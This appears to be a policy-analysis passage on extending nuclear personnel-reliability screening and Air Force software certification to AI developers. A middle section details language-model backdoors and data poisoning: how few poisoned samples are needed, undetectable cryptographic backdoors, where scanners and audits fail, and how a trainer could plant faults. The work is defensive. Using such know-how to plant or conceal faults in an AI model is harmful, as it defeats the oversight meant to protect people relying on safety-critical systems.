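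One personnel rule reaches well beyond weapon crews and restricts people because of what they know. The Air Force commissions studies of how an insider or outsider could bring about an unauthorized launch. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, anyone who has had access to these studies, including a contractor, may never again serve on a two-person team that controls, operates or maintains a nuclear weapon system. People sign a letter accepting this limit before they see the material, and they can decline without prejudice. The Safety Center keeps a master list of everyone who has had access. People on the list may still supervise a two-person team, but they can't be one of its two members. Companies that supplied a system can't bid to study it. The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch and Launch Action Studies* (1993) already included assignment limits of this kind.

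The Air Force keeps the people on that list from hands-on work with a weapon because they know in detail how to misuse it, not because they have done anything wrong. It similarly keeps software developers from knowing the tests and checkers from changing the code.

In machine-learning teams, the person who trains the model commonly also sets aside the examples that the test engineers will use, so the person best placed to plant a fault knows what the test contains. An NSCCA team would collect its own test examples and keep them secret. Any team building military AI could copy that practice without waiting for a decision about the PRP.

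### Testing a neural network against the rules

A neural network consists of a short program that does arithmetic and a large file of weights that determine the result. The weights clearly fall within the software manual's scope, because the Department of the Air Force counts data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. The table covers networks whose weights stay fixed after training.

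| Rule | Result for a network with fixed weights |
|---|---|
| Checkers can read and audit the source | Fails, except for very small models |
| Software does nothing beyond its authorized functions | No accepted way to show it |
| A rebuild matches the delivered product | Possible for smaller models, with effort |
| No unused code | Passes, but the test reveals little |
| Deterministic execution | Can pass |
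| No code that modifies itself | Doesn't arise while the weights stay fixed |
| No general-purpose computer affecting critical signals | Small models can pass; large ones fail |

The program that does the network's arithmetic is easy to read, but reading it reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. The network fails the check whether its weights count as source code or as the output of a build process. As source code, the weights can't be understood by inspection. If they are build output, the source is the training code and training examples, and the checkers would have to audit perhaps millions of recordings without knowing which ones matter. A formula with a dozen terms or a small decision tree could pass, and for some tasks near a weapon that may be all engineers need.

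The Air Force words its demand for readable source code as guidance, so the Safety Center might accept a substitute. The requirement to verify that the system does nothing unauthorized is mandatory and harder to meet. Testing alone can't prove this for complicated conventional software either, but checkers can look for code that serves no purpose and ask why it's there. They can't do the same with a model's weights, because a sabotaged weight looks like any other.

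Rebuilding is more promising. Checkers can easily recompile the arithmetic program and copy the weights into it, and the result will match the delivered product, but this shows only that the delivered weights are the ones the checkers received. To learn where the weights came from, the checkers would have to repeat the training with the same examples in the same order, the same random starting numbers, and the same software and hardware. Even then the weights might differ slightly, because graphics processors can add long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the order matter. Engineers can force a fixed order, but training then runs more slowly. Repeating the training is practical for a small classifier. For a model built on a supplier's base model, the checkers would also need the supplier's data and a great deal of computing power. A perfect match would prove only that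 the weights came from the declared examples, which could contain a planted fault.

In ordinary software, the ban on unused code helps testers find sabotage. If a saboteur adds an instruction that runs only on a certain date, testers who record which lines have run will notice that it never does. In a neural network, nearly every line of code runs for every input, so a single test can cover the whole program. A fault hidden in the weights would not show up as an unused line.

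The requirement for determinism need not rule out neural networks. The strict rule applies to software that cancels a critical signal or issues a safing command, although the Air Force also expects developers' coding standards to call for deterministic execution more generally. A network with fixed weights can give the same output every time for the same input, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, but engineers can switch that off. A deterministic network can still be unpredictable, because two radar tracks that look identical to a person might differ slightly in the data and produce different outputs.

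A model that kept learning in service would break the rules, since units may field only the certified configuration. The rules allow retraining between releases, but any change to the weights of a nuclear critical model would count as a change to nuclear critical software, so the checkers would have to review it again. Repeated reviews would be slow for a model that needs new data whenever an adversary fields a new missile. Developers could update the model continuously only if it stayed outside the nuclear critical software and sent no data into it.

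Hardware rules would exclude most large models. The Air Force doesn't allow a general-purpose computer to affect critical signals, and large models usually run on general-purpose servers. It also recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new software and bars just-in-time compilation, which many machine-learning tools use to translate code while a program is running. Engineers could meet these rules by rewriting a small network in C or building it into a chip.

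The Department of the Air Force's (2023) general design manual for nuclear weapon systems limits nuclear safety design certification to the design. The Safety Center has no duty to confirm that the factory followed it, and critical hardware goes through a separate test before use. A neural network's design might be a list of layers and sizes, which provides almost no evidence about safety. The network's behavior comes from training, which is more like fabrication. The software manual partly addresses this problem, because it covers data files and requires the fielded version to be identical to the certified one.

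A program office that can't meet a rule may request a deviation. The Department of the Air Force's surety instruction then requires a probabilistic risk assessment showing that the alternative measures keep the overall risk acceptable. Very small probabilities are difficult to establish by testing. If a model makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its dangerous error rate is below 3/*n*. They would need about three million trials without a dangerous error to support a limit of one in a million. The Energy Department's limit for a premature detonation in normal conditions is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. A single piece of software wouldn't have to meet that limit alone, because other barriers would stand between its error and a detonation. But the 3/*n* calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and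 a saboteur would pick a case that the testers hadn't thought of.

Putting the model's trainers in the PRP wouldn't satisfy any of the rules in the table, because the trainers' reliability doesn't make a neural network any more readable. Reliability certification could at most be one of the compensating measures in a request for a deviation. The present rules mostly keep neural networks out of the most tightly controlled software, so there may be few trainers to certify.

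### Which AI uses matter most

AI is most directly relevant to nuclear weapons when it is on the path of a critical signal. A model would be on that path if it confirmed a target's location before the fuze could work, or determined whether a fault was serious enough for a safing command. Either model would need NSCCA. The Air Force also expects designers to avoid systems that prearm a weapon automatically unless someone intervenes, and the software may not launch or release a weapon without two distinct human actions earlier in the sequence. Close to the weapon, it would not be enough for a person to be on the loop, meaning only supervising and able to object.

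According to TWZ, officials wanted AI to help relay orders. A model that only chose the radio route for an encrypted order would resemble the format converter. It couldn't forge an order, because the receiver would check the order's authenticity. It could delay or lose one, though, which would be a reliability fault under the software manual's reasoning. The PRP's catch-all for near-single-point failures in command and control seems to fit this danger better.

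Warning software, even a model that most of the system depends on, is outside the software manual. The manual covers software that handles data for targeting, authorizing, launching or monitoring American weapons or making them safe, and a program that looks for foreign missiles does none of these.

This is a gap in the software rules, although warning systems go through other military testing. The manual's test begins when an authorized person decides to act, but a false warning does its damage earlier, by influencing that decision. A model that falsely reported an attack could contribute to a nuclear war without interacting with a critical signal.

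The Air Force has faced a similar problem in navigation. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that use different physics, such as an inertial sensor and a radar, the sources may not need NSATE. But the program that merges them into one position would most likely need NSCCA, because a fault there would defeat both. Missile warning has the same structure, with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and ground radars that track the missile in flight. By that logic, a classifier on one satellite could go without the strictest check, but a model that fused satellite and radar reports should get it. Officials would need a new rule to require this, but it would follow the principle already used for navigation.

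Decision-support tools rank lower, with some exceptions. The closest existing case is aircraft mission-planning software, which needs no nuclear safety design certification even though it may produce a weapon's target coordinates. The Department of the Air Force reasons that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system.

The same reasoning covers AI that recommends targets or summarizes the evidence of an attack, but only on the question of authorization. A person still gives the order, and the software can't act without one. However, entering coordinates shows only that the operator meant to enter them, not that they're correct. With conventional planning software, the crew can compare the coordinates with a strike order that came from somewhere else. If an AI system chose the target, any mistake in that choice would also appear in the strike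 order. A commander with a few minutes to read a summary of sensor reports may also have no other source to consult.

There is still a good argument for keeping the exemption for AI advice. Commanders have always relied on advice they couldn't fully check, including from radar operators and intelligence analysts, and nobody can certify everything that might influence a nuclear decision. A reasonable compromise would exempt AI advice when the user has an independent source and enough time to check the advice against it. Otherwise, the tool should be treated like the warning models that most of the system depends on.

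The PRP and the software rules also differ on targeting. If AI produced nuclear targeting materials, its developers would arguably hold critical PRP positions, while the model could be exempt as planning software. It would be odd to monitor engineers for signs of debt and drinking without ever examining the model they built.

AI for maintenance and logistics generally matters least, but some of it can directly affect weapon safety. Software that verifies a critical component before technicians install it normally needs NSATE, as does test equipment that could wrongly pass a damaged part of the system that makes a weapon safe. Suppose a maintenance unit used a model to judge from electrical readings whether such a part was still sound. A saboteur who trained the model to ignore one kind of damage could leave a crew unable to make the weapon safe, and the crew would find out only when they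 tried. The Air Force would apply a stricter nuclear safety check to this model than to a missile-warning classifier. A model that only forecasts demand for spare tires would need no such check, and its developers would have no access covered by the PRP.

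## Undetected changes: what one data curator or model trainer could do

The argument for coverage assumes that one developer could plant a fault that normal testing would miss. Engineers normally test a model by running it on examples held back from training and counting the errors. This works well for faults that show up often. A backdoor causes errors only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can score well on any test set that lacks the trigger.

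A backdoor may barely change a model's ordinary test scores. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports experiments on small add-ons that adapt a language model to one task, trained on data that included a few altered examples. The backdoor worked 1.7 percent of the time with 10 altered examples and every time with 25. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7 percent both with 25 altered examples and with none, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to worry. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold could shift.

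The trigger doesn't have to be a secret phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built some language models that turned negative whenever a certain famous person came up, with no special word in the prompt. A warning system's equivalent would be a model that fails on one type of missile. Ordinary testing would expose that fault if the testers had recordings of the missile, but they are least likely to have recordings of a new missile, which they would most want the model to recognize.

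### How many altered examples it takes

Earlier research on poisoning a language model's initial training generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave each an amount of text suited to its size. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller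 sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted fault was a simple one, meant to make the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

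The team also fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights, mixing poisoned examples into sets of 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary ones so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Without the trigger, the models kept refusing such requests, and their general abilities barely changed.

Producing gibberish is probably one of the easiest faults to teach a model, and a saboteur who wanted a warning model to miss an attack would need something subtler. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally do before releasing a model. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened it.

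Two more recent papers support the main finding and extend it. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tested a more complicated fault, in a model that acts as an agent and uses software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the fault, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random numbers used in training, and the usual measure of training progress gave no warning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a fault planted in 0.1 percent of a base model's training text survived later training that was otherwise clean. A contractor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a supplier's model on trustworthy data will remove a planted fault.

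The thresholds in these experiments, all on language models, range from 25 examples to about 1,000, depending on the model and the fault. A classifier of missile tracks is a different kind of model, and its threshold could be higher or lower.

### What a random audit would find

If a curator alters the data, an auditor can look for the altered items by checking a random sample. The chance of finding any depends mostly on how rare they are.

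Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and its poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long, the training set contains about 155 million documents, of which a curator would have to alter 250, or one in 620,000. If an auditor checks a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the documents, and *k* documents are altered, the chance of drawing at least one altered document is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. The table applies this formula to three training sets. The numbers of altered documents come from the experiments above, but the sizes of the two smaller sets are illustrative.

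| Training set | Altered items | Share altered | Chance that an audit of 1,000 draws one | Audit needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 million documents | 250 | 0.00016 percent | 0.16 percent | About 1.8 million |
| 10,000 examples | 25 | 0.25 percent | 93 percent | About 1,100 |
| 100,000 examples | 1,000 | 1 percent | Over 99.9 percent | About 300 |

At a minute per document, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to read 1.8 million documents, so auditing a base model's training data by hand is impractical. A curator who had to alter one example in every hundred in a fine-tuning set would run a much higher risk of being caught, provided that somebody audits the set.

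These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every altered item they check. An auditor who can compare a radar track's label with an independent record of the launch probably would. If the auditor recognized only one altered item in ten, the audit of the 100,000-example set would have to grow from about 300 items to about 3,000. For the 10,000-example set, even checking every item would give only a 93 percent chance of catching at least one altered item.

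An auditor also can't detect omissions by examining the data alone, and would need a separate list of what the set should contain. For example, a curator could leave out recordings of a certain kind of launch so that the model never learns to recognize it.

### What cryptographers have proved

A trainer may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer who hires a company to train a classifier could detect such a backdoor. In its example, a bank wants software to approve or reject loans. A dishonest company could hide a mechanism in the classifier and then sell applicants a small change to their paperwork that guarantees approval.

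They proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Someone with the key can change any input slightly and get whatever output they want. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. This result concerns testers who can only run the model. Someone who examined its internals might see the added mechanism.

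The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the tester gets the weights, the training data and those random numbers, no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features and for a simple type of neural network with one hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For random Fourier features, these are lattice problems (about regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers generally believe to be hard.

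The paper calls the second result a proof of concept and leaves open whether it extends to other popular training methods. If its assumptions hold, the result shows that no general-purpose detector can work for every kind of model, but it doesn't show that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a large modern network. Building such a backdoor also takes considerable cryptographic skill, which most disgruntled engineers don't have.

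This result matters for NSCCA, the Air Force's strictest software check, because checkers who repeat a model's training with the trainer's random numbers could reproduce the backdoor exactly and take the match as reassurance. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that the customer supply the random numbers. For a small classifier, the checkers could pick their own numbers, retrain the model and field the retrained version. This protects against a trainer who only carries out an agreed training procedure, but it helps much less if the customer depends on the trainer to design that procedure.

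The other remedies are weaker. Extra training might disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change the inputs.

Someone who can influence only the labels is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a person can't install a trigger rule that stays secret in the cryptographic sense. A defender with as many labeled examples as the model needed to learn the rule could run the same training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models fitted the theory.

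Kaneko's proof concerns working out a backdoor's trigger rule from examples of the trigger, which the defender must already have. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also doesn't cover inputs crafted around a secret, so it limits a labeler more than a curator who can write or edit the examples.

### How often scanners find a planted fault

Scanners are programs that examine a finished model for signs of a backdoor. One of the best results for language models comes from Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which found that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples. Its scanner gets the model to repeat memorized text, looks for strings that keep coming up, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence and flagged none of 13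 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the trigger was present.

The scanner detected the simpler fault about 88 percent of the time. It was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. Microsoft cautions in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and that it hasn't tried the method on models that handle more than text. The method could struggle with a subtler fault like the one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), where only one of 512 texts sampled from the backdoored model had anything to do with the backdoor.

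Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion weights, to compare ways of recovering a trigger. They assumed a defender who knows what bad behavior to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three automated search methods never found the trigger. Trying each of about 24,000 candidate words found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. They concluded that no method reliably exposes every backdoor.

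Some scanners examine the weights directly. The one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had only been trained with a different setting, but after a correction it flagged none of the six. In its first trial, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models and all five clean ones. A scanner that flags every model is of little use to an official deciding which one to field.

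Image software is closer to what a military sensor would use. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a new scanner correctly judged about 96 percent of object-detection models in the main tests. An existing scanner scored 50 percent on the same models, no better than chance.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI in 2019 to find hidden faults in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes detectors from four teams that got perfect scores on one set of language models. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, performance varied a lot and in the worst case fell to roughly random guessing. But in an earlier round on a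 different task, weaker backdoors lowered most scores only slightly.

Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses on their own. For example, a model might learn to recognize cows by the grass they usually stand on. These "natural" trojans cause false alarms, and they would make sabotage hard to prove because an engineer could plausibly blame an accidental flaw in the data.

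The 88 percent figure probably overstates how often checkers would catch a fault planted in a nuclear component by an insider who knows about the published scanners and can try them on the model before delivering it. It may understate the rate for a program that keeps good records, because most of these scanners work without the training data, while NSCCA checkers could demand the data, the code and a retrained copy for comparison. Nobody has published a detection rate under those conditions, so officials who want to rely on scanning would have to measure it themselves.

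### Insiders who have tampered with AI systems

The clearest public case of alleged sabotage during training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with AI model training (Fortune, 2024). The company alleges that the intern, a doctoral student, tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. It dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance said the tampering disrupted one research project but no official products.

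If the allegations are true, an intern interfered with a training project for weeks, which suggests that the insider threat isn't limited to senior staff with special privileges. But the intern is accused of disrupting training, and nobody has reported a hidden fault in a finished model. Disruption would matter less to a nuclear program, because it delays a component without corrupting one already in service. Supervisors could in principle notice the alleged motive, a grievance at work, though that doesn't show screening would have stopped this person.

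Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions it receives with each user's question. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The answers stopped within a few hours.

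xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised to publish its prompts and to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review. It didn't say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This was also the second such episode. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out.

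The Grok case is good evidence that a review rule can fail when the software doesn't enforce it, but it is weak evidence about hidden faults. A prompt is ordinary text, so xAI could read the change and undo it. The results were also so strange that users noticed at once. A warning model has far fewer users, and a planted fault in one might not appear until a real attack.

Neither case involved a backdoor. The other insider incidents that Reese and colleagues list, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, involve alleged theft of code or trade secrets. Theft is probably more common than sabotage because it pays better, but a successful backdoor would also be missing from the public record. The experiments therefore support the claim that a developer could plant a fault unnoticed better than the incidents do.

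### What each job allows

How well the premise holds depends on the job. A labeler can change only the labels on the items they receive. If 20 labelers split 10,000 examples evenly, each handles 500, and a labeler who needed to corrupt 25 would have to mislabel one in 20 of their own items. A second labeler working independently on the same items would expose that pattern fairly quickly. The premise is therefore weak for labelers when a project uses double labeling, and stronger when one person labels everything.

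A curator has more freedom, because they can add, edit and remove examples across the whole set, and possibly nobody else knows what the set looked like before. But the curator has to leave the altered examples in the data, where an auditor can look for them at any time.

The case that one person could make undetected changes is strongest for the model trainer. Trainers usually have the data, so they can do most of what a curator can. They also control the settings and the random numbers, and they could deliver different weights from those the approved training run produced. Only the trainer could plant the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A trainer loses most of this power if independent checkers retrain the model from an audited dataset with their own random numbers. If nobody does that, a trainer working alone could very plausibly plant a fault that normal testing would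 miss.

The person who maintains the training code could corrupt what the model learns without altering the stored dataset, so an audit of the data would find nothing. However, the change would have to be in ordinary code, which reviewers can read. Microsoft describes tampering with such code as a well-understood risk for which malware scanners and standard security practices already exist. The code maintainer is therefore easier to catch than the trainer.

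An evaluator, who tests the finished model, can't plant a fault in it, but they can ignore one, leave awkward cases out of the test, or tell the trainer what the test contains. An evaluator is therefore dangerous mainly in combination with someone else, or when they also trained the model.

### A comparison with tampering on a weapon

A model's weights have no specification that an inspector could compare them with. A technician who replaces a part in a weapon can also do serious harm, but an inspector who suspects a problem can remove the part, measure it and compare it with the drawing.

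A bad part also usually affects one weapon, whereas a corrupted model reaches every machine that installs the update. If a warning system ran the same model at several sites, they would all fail together on the same input, and comparing sites would not reveal the fault.

A model is also harder to repair than hardware, where a maintenance crew can swap a suspect part for a sound one. Reese and colleagues report that removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender who tries can't be sure it worked. In practice, the program would have to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data.

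A developer who tampers with a model faces one disadvantage that a technician doesn't. A technician's tampering may leave no evidence except the part itself, which could be sealed inside a weapon for years. A developer's work consists entirely of files, so if the program keeps the data, the code, the random numbers and every version of the weights in storage that the developer can't alter, investigators can examine them again whenever a better scanner becomes available.

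## Earlier extensions of reliability coverage to computer staff and scientists

Officials might reasonably want to know more about a model trainer who could plant a fault that ordinary tests miss. They have faced similar choices about other people who never touch a weapon but could still do great harm. The Department of Energy gave its weapons sites a way to add almost any dangerous job to its Human Reliability Program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, extended its screening to people who can affect a plant through a computer. A federal advisory board recommended against a national reliability program for biologists who work with deadly pathogens.

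### How two DOE programs became one

DOE used to run separate programs for two groups of workers. In 1989 it created the Personnel Security Assurance Program for people with access to special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and others who could do unacceptable damage to national security. The Personnel Assurance Program covered hands-on work with nuclear explosives and aimed to prevent an accidental or unauthorized detonation. DOE wrote that program's long-standing procedures into regulation in 1998.

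DOE's *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging the two programs because they had grown so alike that DOE could no longer justify paying to run both. The merger also tightened the rules. DOE wanted everyone to have the psychological evaluations that explosives workers already had, fill in an annual security questionnaire, and take random alcohol tests. It anticipated a privacy objection to the alcohol tests and argued that its interest in unimpaired workers outweighed the "diminished privacy expectations" of people in these jobs. It cited the Transportation Department's evidence that some people perform worse with as little as 0.02 percent alcohol in their blood.

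DOE scheduled public hearings in Albuquerque, Livermore, Amarillo and Oak Ridge, and issued the final rule in January 2004. Under the proposal, everyone in the program had to take a counterintelligence polygraph, but according to a later DOE guide for employees, each site now designates the positions that need a counterintelligence evaluation.

The merged program also covered some people because of what they knew. DOE proposed to certify anyone with access to information about weaknesses in the protection of nuclear explosives or material during transport, and expected this to bring in some people neither old program had covered. A planner who never goes near a convoy can therefore need the same certification as its driver. The Air Force takes a different approach and does not let people who have seen its studies of unauthorized launch serve on two-person teams.

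### The clause for jobs that DOE didn't list

The current regulation is *Human Reliability Program* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Section 712.10 lists the jobs that always require certification. They involve access to the most tightly protected quantities of special nuclear material, work with nuclear explosives or selected components, or access to the transport information described above.

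A separate clause allows a site to nominate any other position that "affords the potential to significantly impact national security or cause unacceptable damage." DOE carried this idea over from the 1989 program.

The senior federal manager at the site or the official who manages the HRP there, whom a contractor may appoint, can make the nomination. Either official must first analyze the risks that the position poses to the particular program. If tighter physical, administrative or other controls would make certification unnecessary, the site must adopt them instead, if practicable. Otherwise the nomination goes to the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration or another senior DOE official for approval.

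DOE defines "unacceptable damage" narrowly, as an incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation, an explosion or fire in a weapon's high explosive, the loss or misuse of special nuclear material, or an interruption of nuclear explosive operations that seriously affects national security. Few AI engineers could cause any of these. But the clause also covers positions that could "significantly impact national security," a phrase DOE doesn't define.

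The HRP's definition of access is even more physical than the PRP's, because it depends on being near or in control of a nuclear explosive or special nuclear material. A model trainer at a desk wouldn't meet it. But the HRP's nomination clause doesn't mention access, so a manager can nominate someone without deciding whether they have it, which is the question that makes the PRP so hard to apply to software.

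### Nominating a model trainer at a weapons laboratory

A weapons laboratory could probably nominate a model trainer under today's rule. Suppose a laboratory trained a model to predict from inspection data which warheads contain badly aged parts, and engineers relied on it to choose which warheads to take apart. A trainer who taught the model to overlook one kind of cracking could leave faulty weapons in the stockpile for years. A manager could plausibly argue that this would significantly affect national security, though it would not count as unacceptable damage. Working for a contractor would not rule the trainer out, because DOE applies the HRP to contractors and to subcontractors at every level.

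The requirement to try other controls first would be harder to satisfy. The manager would have to consider whether independent retraining, a locked dataset or a second person's approval would be enough. If engineers also dismantled a random sample of warheads regardless of the model's predictions, they would have a decent chance of noticing the problem without knowing anything about the trainer.

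These controls are probably feasible for a small classifier, in which case the nomination would fail. The case for nomination is stronger when the laboratory has adapted a supplier's base model that its own staff can't retrain from scratch. Even then, certifying the laboratory's trainer would leave the supplier's staff uncovered unless the supplier was a subcontractor.

No public record shows that DOE has ever designated a data curator or model trainer for reliability coverage. That is weak evidence that it hasn't, since the regulation doesn't require sites to publish the positions they designate.

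A trainer who entered the program would need a Q clearance, DOE's equivalent of Top Secret. Every year the trainer would go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychological interview, a management evaluation and a check of the security file, plus at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test. The trainer would take a written psychological test at the start and every third year. The trainer would also have to report any condition that needed medication or treatment, and see the program's medical staff before returning from five or more consecutive days of sick leave. DOE resolves any doubt about a person's eligibility against that person.

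DOE also allows for jobs that become sensitive after someone is already doing them. The person must sign the releases and complete the initial instruction immediately, and the site then expedites the remaining requirements. A laboratory that realized halfway through a project that its model mattered more than expected could bring the trainer into the program without stopping work for months.

The weapons laboratories are the easiest place to test covering AI developers, because under the HRP a site can initiate the coverage. Under the PRP, the military services can't create new requirements of their own. But the HRP would not cover developers at a company that trains warning software for the Space Force, because the company doesn't work for DOE.

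DOE will probably have to revisit the regulation in any case. In May, DOE (2026) issued a rule under which 28 parts of its regulations would expire unless the energy secretary extended them. Most would expire after a year, but the HRP regulation would last five because the program helps protect DOE's people, facilities, materials and information. The rule was due to take effect on July 13 unless DOE received significant objections. A periodic review would be a natural time to decide whether to name AI jobs in section 712.10.

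### Reactor staff who work through a computer

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered nuclear power plants to strengthen their security, including their checks on staff. Over the next several years, it made those orders permanent regulations and added to them. One addition, in a rule that took effect in May 2009, dealt with people who could harm a plant electronically (NRC, 2009).

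The 2025 text of *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers anyone whose duties let them "take actions by electronic means, either on site or remotely," that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A plant must therefore screen a network engineer with such access, even one who works from another state and never visits.

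The screening resembles a reliability program. The plant checks the person's identity, work history, credit, references and criminal record, and a psychologist or psychiatrist gives them a standard personality test. Colleagues learn to recognize worrying behavior, pass an exam on it and take a refresher about once a year. Everyone in the program must report their own arrests and most other legal trouble.

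People with administrative control over plant computers, including network administrators and the staff who secure the networks, face additional screening. Section 73.56 puts them in the same group as armed guards and reactor operators. They have an initial clinical interview even if their psychological test results are normal. The plant repeats their criminal and credit checks every three years instead of every five, and has them reassessed psychologically every five years.

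In addition to screening, the NRC has a companion regulation, section 73.54, that requires plants to identify the digital systems that matter for safety and security and to protect their data and software from tampering. According to the eCFR, plants must also evaluate any modification to those systems before making it. A network administrator must therefore be trustworthy and submit changes for review.

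Whether the clause covers the people who write a plant's software depends on what they can do. It covers a vendor's programmer who can log in and update a running system, because that person could take harmful actions remotely. It doesn't seem to cover a programmer who wrote the same code five years earlier and has no connection to the plant, though a plant may choose to include a vendor's employees.

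### What industry said

When the NRC proposed its security rule, some commenters asked it to allow short-term "escorted digital access," presumably so that an outside technician could log in while a screened employee watched. The NRC answered that section 73.56 dealt only with unescorted access and that section 73.54 covered cybersecurity. But section 73.54 doesn't explain how to escort someone on a network either. The PRP exempts people under observation without explaining how to observe them on a network, a problem an AI team would face immediately.

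Commenters also objected to the cost of repeating psychological assessments every five years for everyone with access. The NRC largely agreed that this would add cost for little benefit, and limited the requirement to people in the critical jobs, including those who control plant computers. It was less sympathetic to the complaint that psychological tests hadn't been shown to identify untrustworthy people. It cited a large body of research and noted that testing was only one part of the screening. It also cited the intelligence agencies' long use of one well-known personality test, though long use is weak evidence that a test works.

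The NRC could not require FBI fingerprint checks for everyone who could affect a reactor, because Congress had authorized them only for people seeking unescorted physical access to a plant. People who could affect the reactor from a distant office but would never enter the protected area had to go through a different criminal-record search, which could be weaker than the check on a janitor with unescorted access.

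The NRC also admitted that many supervisors no longer work closely enough with their staff to judge them. It kept the annual supervisory review and added an interview for employees whose supervisors hadn't seen them often. For an engineer who trains models from home, this interview might be the most substantial contact with a supervisor all year.

### Screening people before a plant is running

Reactor construction workers are a closer match for AI developers than the staff who run the reactor, because what construction workers do wrong may matter only years later. *Security during the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Branch and Baker, 2009), written for the NRC, examined whether these workers needed screening. Branch and Baker reviewed the literature, consulted security and construction experts, and attended a workshop on the subject.

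Branch and Baker emphasized threats in which someone does damage during construction and the consequences come after the plant starts up. Their list of credible threats included compromised safety and security systems, "especially software systems," whether by sabotage or accumulated errors. They concluded that normal quality control did not protect adequately against these threats and that there was a basis for personnel security during construction. They also found that owners rarely added such measures unless a regulation or contract required them, and experts warned that cost and schedule pressure led owners to accept more risk than the public should. Branch and Baker did not weigh costs against benefits and drew much of their evidence from expert opinion, so their study is stronger evidence that the danger is credible than that screening is worth the money.

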